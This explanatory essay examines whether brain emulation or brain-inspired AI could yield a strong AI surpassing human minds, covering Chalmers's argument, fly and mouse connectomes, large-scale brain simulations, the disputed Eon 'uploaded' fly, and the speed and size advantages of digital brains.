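# Could a strong AI built from a model of the human brain be made better than any human brain, and what would that risk?

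## What does it mean to build a strong AI from a model of the brain?

A strong AI is an artificial intelligence that matches human ability across nearly all mental tasks, whether or not it is conscious. One old proposal is to base it on the human brain, because the brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence and is made of physical parts. A "brain model" is any AI whose design comes from the brain, whether it copies the brain closely or borrows its principles. Nobody has built a brain model with human-level ability, so claims about what one could do rest on argument and calculation. The available measurements are of much smaller things, such as computer models of single neurons.

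Neurons are cells that pass electrical signals. A neuron collects input on thin branches called dendrites, and when the combined input is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along an output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning and memory to those changes. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, has thousands of synapses on its dendrites (*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, 2015). A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, but it can leave out much that affects how the circuit runs. For example, the electron microscopes used to make most connectomes reveal little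 about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors receive them (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

### Two routes from brain to machine

Whole brain emulation copies one particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of an Oxford workshop, describes scanning the brain's structure in detail, then building software so faithful to that structure that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain.

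They separate this from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. In symbols, suppose the brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I and gives outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of the brain probably couldn't meet either definition strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system soon diverges from any copy that starts in a slightly different state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which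 is that the model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

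Emulating a brain requires little theory of the mind. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, it requires a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Someone could in principle have both without knowing how they produce intelligence. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* divides the work in the same way, into scanning (reading out which neurons connect, through which synapses and how strongly) and functionalization (learning the rules by which neurons compute, and how those rules play out over time). Even a perfect scan could not be run as an emulation without those rules.

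Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop, thought its white paper neglected this second job. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he objected that the paper dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs.

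Brain-like AI, also known as neuromorphic AI, uses the brain's learning methods or layout without copying any individual's brain. Its designers don't need to scan a particular person, but they do need to understand why a piece of cortex is organised as it is and which of its features make it work, which an emulator can largely do without knowing. A central uncertainty in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) was how hard it would be for neuroscience to learn enough about brains for a bottom-up, brain-inspired approach to succeed. The line between brain-like AI and other AI is blurred. Ordinary artificial neural networks also descend from an idea about neurons, but the units in most of them have few synapses and no dendrites, so they borrow very little from the brain.

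### How much detail does a copy need?

A model must copy the brain in enough detail to preserve the brain's abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules (level 1) down to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). The computing power needed rises steeply with the level of detail, but a less detailed model requires more understanding of the brain, because the modeller has to know what each larger part computes before replacing it with something simpler.

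The simplest useful description treats the cell as a threshold unit. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version, the neuron is a single point with a voltage V that follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

The input current I raises the voltage V, and R sets how strongly it does so. The voltage also leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a rate set by τ. When V passes a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. This is a spiking neuron model, at level 4 of the roadmap's scale. All the cell's synapses connect at a single point in the model, so an input has the same effect wherever on the branches it arrives.

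In a real pyramidal cell, it matters where on the dendrites inputs arrive. An electrical model with branches (level 5) divides the dendrites into many small compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. In this model, inputs that arrive close together on one branch can reinforce each other, largely because of NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited.

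Beniaguev, Segev and London (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, measured how much complexity this adds. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a cortical pyramidal neuron to the millisecond, and needed five to eight layers. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) compares this result with 2003 work by Poirazi and Mel, who described the same type of cell with a two-layer network. Such earlier studies aimed to predict average firing rates and ignored the timing of individual spikes. The review also reports that when Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer was enough.

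The target in these experiments was a realistic computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, so the result measures the complexity of the best available description of the cell. The result is good evidence that a threshold unit leaves out much of what such a neuron does. It doesn't show whether intelligence depends on what is left out, since a large network of simple units might do the same job in a different way.

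A chemical description adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other substances in each compartment (level 6), then proteins and gene activity (level 7). Much of this chemistry affects how synapses strengthen or weaken and how cells adjust their excitability over minutes, hours or days. A model without it might predict the next second of activity well but fail to learn anything over the course of a day.

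Whether a modeller can stop at one of these levels depends on what physicists call scale separation. In a laser, the large-scale behaviour of the light follows its own equations, so physicists can predict it without tracking each atom. Turbulent fluids lack this separation. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain resembles the laser at some level between atoms and whole regions, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, a small group of people already interested in the project judged that the required level was probably between 4 and 6, though two suggested that levels 8 or 9 might be needed at least initially. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the choice of necessary details as a central unresolved question, and list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and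 signalling peptides among the candidates.

The level of detail needed may also depend on the goal. For a strong AI, it would be enough to build what the roadmap calls a species-generic emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity but no particular person's memories. Reproducing one person is more demanding. Several workshop participants thought that preserving what is individual about a brain would take at least level 5.

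### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the thought that a copied brain would be intelligent into an explicit argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that within centuries there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, unless something stops people from using the capacity. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention might do so. His page *Papers on AI and Computation* mentions the 26 commentaries on the paper and his reply to them.

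In the first premise, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Other organs fit that description, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the mind is more than any machine. His argument relied on Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement that cannot be proved within it. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so cannot be such a system. But to see this, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody is in a position to know that about a formal description of an entire human brain.

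Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical influences the brain and shapes behaviour. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that nonphysical processes affect neurons in ways no emulation could reproduce. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued against the second premise, denying that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Dreyfus objected to the view that the mind works by applying explicit rules to symbols. A brain emulation doesn't depend on that view, because it simulates voltages and synapses, from which thought would emerge. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of roughly this kind.

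Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer in the usual sense, and that engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. This reply defends artificial intelligence in general, but not whole brain emulation, which is by definition software. If Penrose were right, an ordinary computer could not run the model, and a device that could run it might not be as easy to copy and edit as software. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore list as an assumption that the brain's activity is computable, or that the uncomputable parts make no relevant difference to behaviour.

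The case for this premise has a more practical gap. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so they can, in principle, simulate a brain. But a molecule-by-molecule copy might need more data and computation than anyone will ever have, so the second premise relies heavily on scale separation. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that emulation would be extremely difficult but feasible to engineer if only the wiring between neurons mattered. If neurochemistry matters too, he argues, the path is much less clear.

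The third premise provoked the best-known objections. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person gives good answers without understanding them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Ned Block described a machine that produces sensible conversation by looking up stored replies, and denied that it would be intelligent. Block's objection applies poorly to an emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its answers. Searle's does apply, since he held that even a perfect simulation of a brain might lack a mind.

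Chalmers disagrees with Searle, but his argument does not require Searle to be wrong, because he stipulates that the measure of intelligence is behaviour and dispositions to behave. This measure suits questions of risk, since a system that could plan a military campaign as well as the best general would have the same effect on the world whether or not it understood anything.

Under the stipulation, the argument does not depend on whether the model is conscious, but it still depends on how detailed the model is. Mandelbaum finds it reasonable to define a belief by the role it plays, but much less obvious that experiences or motivations can be defined this way. If behaviour is the test, experiences can be set aside but motivations cannot, because they govern what a system does. A copy that preserved a person's reasoning but not the chemistry behind their moods and drives could solve the same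 problems and still act quite differently.

Chalmers's three premises concern only emulation. For brain-like AI, he separately makes a looser argument that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The argument's weak point is that evolution may have needed an enormously long time or a lot of luck.

### Better than any human brain

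An emulation of an ordinary person would be a strong AI, but it would be no better than that person. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the ablest people in almost every area, from science to wisdom and dealing with others.

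These definitions assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which some researchers deny even for humans. Chalmers shows that we can instead compare specific capacities, such as programming or a particular kind of reasoning. On that basis, a brain model is better than any human brain if, at nearly every mental task, it outperforms the best human at that task. This standard is hard to meet, because the best mathematician and the best negotiator are different people, but it is still well short of AI++.

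Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* describes three ways a machine could be superintelligent, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

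In the guide's example, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations are already a kind of collective intelligence, so Bostrom sets the threshold for collective superintelligence far above them. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* defines that threshold as overall performance that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

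Quality is the hardest of the three to measure, since there is no obvious way to tell whether one mind is twice as good as another. But in an essay for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than processing power or memory.

Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. Chalmers assumes that speed alone does not, so a copy of an average person remains AI, not AI+, however fast it runs. The disagreement is mostly about whether to compare minds over equal calendar time or equal thinking time. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than its original does a year of thinking in under nine hours. This gives it an overwhelming advantage over a human with the same deadline, but none over a human who has the full year. In a war or a race to an invention, the deadline matters,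 whereas a problem that has defeated every human for generations may require a different kind of mind. Making an emulation more accurate will not produce such a mind, because past a certain point it only makes the emulation more like its original. Chalmers therefore doubts that emulation alone is an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems.

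## How close is anyone to a working model of a brain?

Nobody has yet made a working emulation of any brain, even a worm's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay from Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons argues that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, a model of hormones and other modulating influences, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all four. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of small animals, and they have built very large simulations with wiring that is mostly invented.

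### Maps of the wiring

To map a nervous system down to its synapses, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The first such map, of the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron.

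In October 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presented the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain. The map came from a single seven-day-old female, and the finished version has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The number of synaptic connections is usually given as about 50 million. Many of these join the same two neurons, so there are only 2.7 million connected pairs, leaving out the weakest links. Software did the tracing, but 287 researchers and a number of volunteers still spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading it, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

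That map stops at the neck, but on 3 September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly that also covers the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*), which makes it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. With the cord included, researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the legs and wings. They can also compare the two sexes neuron by neuron and, in regions that are alike in both, begin to see how much wiring differs between individual flies.

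Maps of vertebrate brains are less complete. Several teams have imaged whole zebrafish larvae at synaptic resolution, but the proofreading continues. Google's team has also released a preliminary dataset that combines brain-wide activity and wiring from the same larva. Such paired measurements are very rare, and a modeller needs both kinds of data to work out what a given piece of wiring does.

The MICrONS project reconstructed around 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses in part of the mouse visual cortex, and the data fill 1.6 petabytes, according to the Allen Institute. The largest comparable human sample is one cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain. Google and Harvard researchers released the data from it in 2021 and published the full analysis in 2024. Google Research estimates that mapping an entire human brain this way could require a zettabyte (a billion terabytes)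 of data, which is beyond current technology.

### What a whole mouse brain would cost

The next large target is the mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take up to 17 years. Wellcome estimated that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is some 3,000 times the effort spent on the female fly, although the mouse brain has only 500 times as many neurons. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so each one takes longer to check.

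Schons now thinks the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million. His estimate assumes three advances:

- **Expansion microscopy.** Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells, enlarging it up to twenty times. Ordinary light microscopes can then follow fine branches that previously required electron microscopes.
- **Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed proteins that give each neuron its own colour under the microscope. If the tracing software loses a branch, it can find the continuation by matching the colour.
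- **Better tracing software.** Google's PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, by Schons's account.

Two of these advances target proofreading, which E11 Bio (2024) puts at more than 95% of the total cost with older methods. Wellcome's figures come to roughly $100–300 per neuron, in line with what zebrafish projects have recently paid, while Schons's come to about $1.40. His projection therefore requires a further seventyfold fall in cost, and in the mouse, whose neurons are harder to trace. At PATHFINDER's speed of 67,200 cubic microns an hour, proofreading a mouse brain of roughly half a cubic centimetre would take about seven million hours, divided among however many proofreaders or machines ran in parallel. That speed would not be enough by itself, so the barcodes would have to remove much of the work.

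Even at Schons's price, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion if the cost rose only in proportion to the number of neurons, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain.

### Simulations

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fly's wiring diagram into a running model in the simplest way available, by treating every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. When a neuron fires, it shifts the voltage of each downstream neuron in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and its predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the shift is up or down. The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread.

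The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function, at least for short, stereotyped reactions such as feeding and grooming. But a fly also learns, courts and navigates, and the model cannot change with experience.

Other researchers have modeled neurons in more detail. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team described a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had nearly 10 million neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that this was fast for such a detailed simulation, since far smaller ones often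 run thousands of times slower than a real brain. He cautioned that a model can run well and still be incomplete or wrong. This one has no plasticity and no neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond), and its sensory input is crude.

Simulations have also reached the human brain's number of neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

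*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of synapses to 100 trillion, using 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. MRI-based data determine how many neurons each small block of brain contains and how likely it is to connect to every other block. The software draws individual synapses at random within those limits, so it can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a seed number whenever that neuron fires instead of storing them all. In a test on part of the model, this method and a compressed index cut memory use to about 22% of the original.

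The method works only because the simulated brain has never learned anything. Learning would give each synapse its own strength, which a random-number generator could not reproduce. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they judged the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain. They compared firing patterns in a normal and an epileptic version of the model, but did not test whether it could perceive, remember or decide anything.

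| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Treatment of each neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, 2024 | over 125,000 | 50 million | single point | traced in one fly |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | databases of mouse cells and connections |
| Human brain at Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | simplified | inferred from MRI |
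| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | single point | random, within limits set by MRI |

Only the smallest of these models uses wiring that someone traced through a real brain, and it has some of the simplest neurons.

### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly moving towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: the connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation.

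He did not explain what the 91% measured. Eon Systems' technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), doesn't mention the figure. The company also released no paper or code with its claim, so the figure can't be evaluated.

The technical account is otherwise candid. Eon had joined together components that other researchers had already published. The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints, which Eon placed in a physics simulator. The two exchanged information every 15 milliseconds:

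1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The software reads a handful of output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as "turn", "go forward" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body carry out the command, and the resulting movement changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the visible skill comes from the fourth step. The controllers had already learned to imitate real flies, so the brain model only had to select a behaviour and steer, without coordinating six legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. Eon also added a model of the fly's visual system, but called its activity "decorative" because it had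 little influence on what the simulated fly did.

Andregg acknowledged two larger gaps. Nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped, so Eon could not trace the neurons that move the muscles. And since the model has no plasticity, the virtual fly can't form long-term memories. According to the technical account, the model also largely lacks hunger, arousal and other internal states, which change how a real fly reacts to the same stimulus. The September 2026 map of the male fly fills part of the first gap because it includes the nerve cord, but it doesn't address the lack of plasticity.

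Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on how to validate emulations, argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body trained to walk will turn almost any signal into a plausible step, which hides the brain model's errors. It also objected that the virtual world was so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, similarly told The Transmitter that he thought any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

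Shiu partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon had shown that a connectome-based model can select among a few ready-made behaviours in a closed loop. That result is useful but falls far short of an upload, because an emulation must reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

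### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), which tested how much a virtual fly's walking proves about the brain model controlling it. They connected a virtual fly's body to a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs.

The team kept the worm network's own parameters fixed and surrounded it with artificial neural networks that translated the fly's sensations into input for the worm's neurons, and the worm's output into commands for the fly's legs. They trained these added networks by deep reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The system earned reward for matching the movements of a real walking fly, and after training the hybrid walked.

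No fly has a worm's brain, so realistic walking could not show that the brain model was right. The learning had taken place in the translators, and Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network could have served as the "brain" equally well. The same problem arises whenever researchers place a flexible, trained component between a brain model and the behaviour they judge it by.

The experiment has weaknesses of its own. In the peer reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that the team had not run the obvious control, replacing the worm's connectome with a random or shuffled one. Without that comparison, the claim about random networks is only a plausible guess. Two reviewers also noted that worm undulation and walking are both rhythmic, so the translators may have exploited a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Behaviour that depends on vision or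 a sense of direction might be much harder to fake.

The sphinx is not an exact reconstruction of Eon's fly either. Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand, and that the learned skill was in the body's controllers. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces. But in both cases, components outside the brain model could produce convincing movement by themselves.

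Better tests compare the model's inner workings with those of a real brain. Researchers can compare its activity with recordings it was not fitted to, or silence a neuron in both the model and a live animal and see whether the effects match. Carboncopies suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that a digital twin of one mouse's visual cortex predicted the locations, types and connections of thousands of neurons, and that researchers confirmed the predictions using electron microscope images from the same mouse. This is much stronger evidence than lifelike movement, though it covers only one part of one brain.

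### Measurement as the limit

If computers can already run 86 billion simple neurons, computing power may not be the main obstacle. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue this in a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*. According to the University of Warwick's summary, *How close are we to building a digital copy*, they propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale" that ranks a brain model by how finely, completely and often researchers have measured the brain it represents, not just by its number of neurons. CerebroSim's extra trillions of synapses would gain it little on this scale, because nobody observed them.

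Zhang and colleagues write about digital twins, models of a particular living person that change as the person changes. They don't expect any single instrument to supply the data, so they propose combining electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types and circuits over larger areas, and MRI of the individual's whole brain. Researchers have tried continuous updating on a small scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2025 simulator that took in electrical recordings from macaques as they arrived and could distinguish an awake animal from an anaesthetised one.

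Part of this argument doesn't apply to strong AI, because someone who only wanted a working human-level mind could use a dead donor's brain, cut it up to map it, and never update the model. But a preserved brain shows only structure, and nobody can yet reliably infer activity from that. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Even recordings of normal activity are often not enough, because many different settings of a model can fit the same data. To tell those settings apart, researchers have to disturb particular neurons and watch what follows, which they can do far more thoroughly in worms and flies than in people. Measurement is therefore a serious obstacle to any human emulation, not only to one of a particular person.

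On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a privately funded project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The Transmitter also reported that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility.

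There are good reasons to doubt that the project could produce an emulation. It will use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and flow, and magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Neither can isolate the spikes of single neurons across the brain. An AI trained on these data might predict a person's brain scans very well and could be valuable in medicine. It would still be a simulation in the strict sense, because it would learn patterns in the measurements but not the cellular mechanism that produced them.

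### Past promises and current forecasts

Predictions about this field have a poor record. When the Human Brain Project began in 2013, its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The project ran for ten years, involved around 500 scientists and received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union, but it did not simulate a human brain.

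The Human Brain Project ran into trouble almost at once. In 2014, its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and scientists protested in an open letter that eventually gathered nearly 800 signatures, according to Nautilus. An independent committee recommended changes to the project's goals, and in early 2015 its board replaced the three-person executive that Markram had led.

The project did produce useful science, as Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports. Its researchers built a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain structures and identified six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. They mapped 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They also began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether personalised brain models could help surgeons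 find where seizures start. Critics inside and outside the project complained that it never combined these results into a whole. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said he saw only "bits of the brain".

In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could take three to eight years, and that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. Schons also expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades. These forecasters work in the field and know its tools well, but they also have reasons to be hopeful about it. The three-to-eight-year forecast will be hard to check because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a successful emulation, and Eon has already claimed one that would meet a loose enough definition.

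Neither forecast directly compares emulation with other kinds of AI, but some people working on emulation write as if other AI will come first. Schons took up the subject largely because he hoped AI modelled on human brains would share human values. He says he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing. Andregg takes the arrival of artificial superintelligence for granted and presents uploading as a way for people to keep up with it.

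That order seems likely. Developers of other AI don't have to wait for anyone to map a brain or work out what each kind of neuron does, and emulation researchers already depend on AI to trace neurons. A strong AI that could do neuroscience might bring human emulation much closer, but by then nobody would need an emulation to have a strong AI.

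## Which limits of the biological brain would a computer model escape?

If someone built a working emulation of an ordinary person, its owners could try to get more out of it without learning anything new about how thought works. They could run it faster, give it more memory, keep it from tiring, or copy it. Bostrom listed these advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The size of each gain has to be calculated, and existing large simulations provide a partial check.

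### Faster parts

By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times faster. A brain model would not think ten million times faster than a person, though, because a processor does very little in one cycle.

A simple processor core performs roughly one arithmetic operation per cycle, and updating a neuron takes a great many. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes a spiking model in which each neuron has about 10,000 synapses, each synapse needs 10 operations per time step, and a simulated second has 1,000 steps. For one neuron, that comes to:

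10,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^8 operations per simulated second

A 2 GHz core could therefore run one neuron at 20 times its natural speed, or 20 of the human brain's 86 billion neurons at natural speed. If the model has to include the neuron's branches and ion channels, the roadmap's estimate works out at about 10^11 operations per second for each neuron, so the same core would run one neuron at a fiftieth of its natural speed.

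Chips perform many operations per cycle by running them in parallel. A brain model would get its speed the same way, with its neurons spread over a huge number of processors. But parallelism only helps within a time step. The steps must run in order, because what a neuron does next depends on the spikes that have just reached it. To run a thousand times faster than real time in one-millisecond steps, a computer must finish each step in a microsecond. On LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network, according to Feng and colleagues.

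Spikes take time to travel along real axons, which gives a simulation time to deliver its messages. In CerebroSim, the average message isn't due until about 76 steps after the neuron fires, and the software uses that time to send messages early. A fast emulation might therefore work if neurons with very short delays between them shared a chip. Even so, a thousandfold speed-up would strain today's networks, however many processors were used. A ten-million-fold speed-up would leave a tenth of a nanosecond for each step, which is less than one cycle of the 2 GHz processor.

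Some published figures don't account for this limit. In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, Sotala (2010) suggested that an AI using efficient algorithms abstracted from the brain might think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds, a speed-up of about 100 million times. He got this figure by comparing total computing power, but acknowledged that extra power might not bring extra speed if the work can't be divided up.

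### Faster signals

Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, while signals between computers can travel at up to the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second. Bostrom uses this difference to calculate how large a brain could be and still work as a single unit. Suppose that any two parts must be able to exchange signals, there and back, within 10 milliseconds. A signal then has 5 milliseconds to travel each way:

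- **Axons:** 120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m
- **Light:** 300,000,000 m/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

A biological brain could be up to about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic one could be up to the size of a dwarf planet. If the electronic brain's signals travelled through glass fibre, where light is about a third slower than in a vacuum, its maximum width would be nearer 1,000 kilometres.

The human brain is much smaller than 60 centimetres, so the speed of the fastest axons can't be the only limit on its size. Bostrom also mentions skull size, the energy neurons consume, cooling and development time. A computer escapes all of these except cooling. But a larger brain isn't necessarily more intelligent, since by his figures a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as a human's. An emulation would start with the same number of neurons as the person it copied, and adding more would mean changing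 the brain's design.

Owners would also have to choose between size and speed. If the emulation runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain, the same exchange of signals has to fit into 10 microseconds, so the machine can be at most 1.5 km across. At ten thousand times, the limit is 150 metres, about the length of a large data centre. A planet-sized mind would have to think slowly or have distant parts that work largely on their own.

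### How much computing would it take?

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s would have a total of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Clusters of this size are realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 chips, could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, and that xAI planned to roughly double it.

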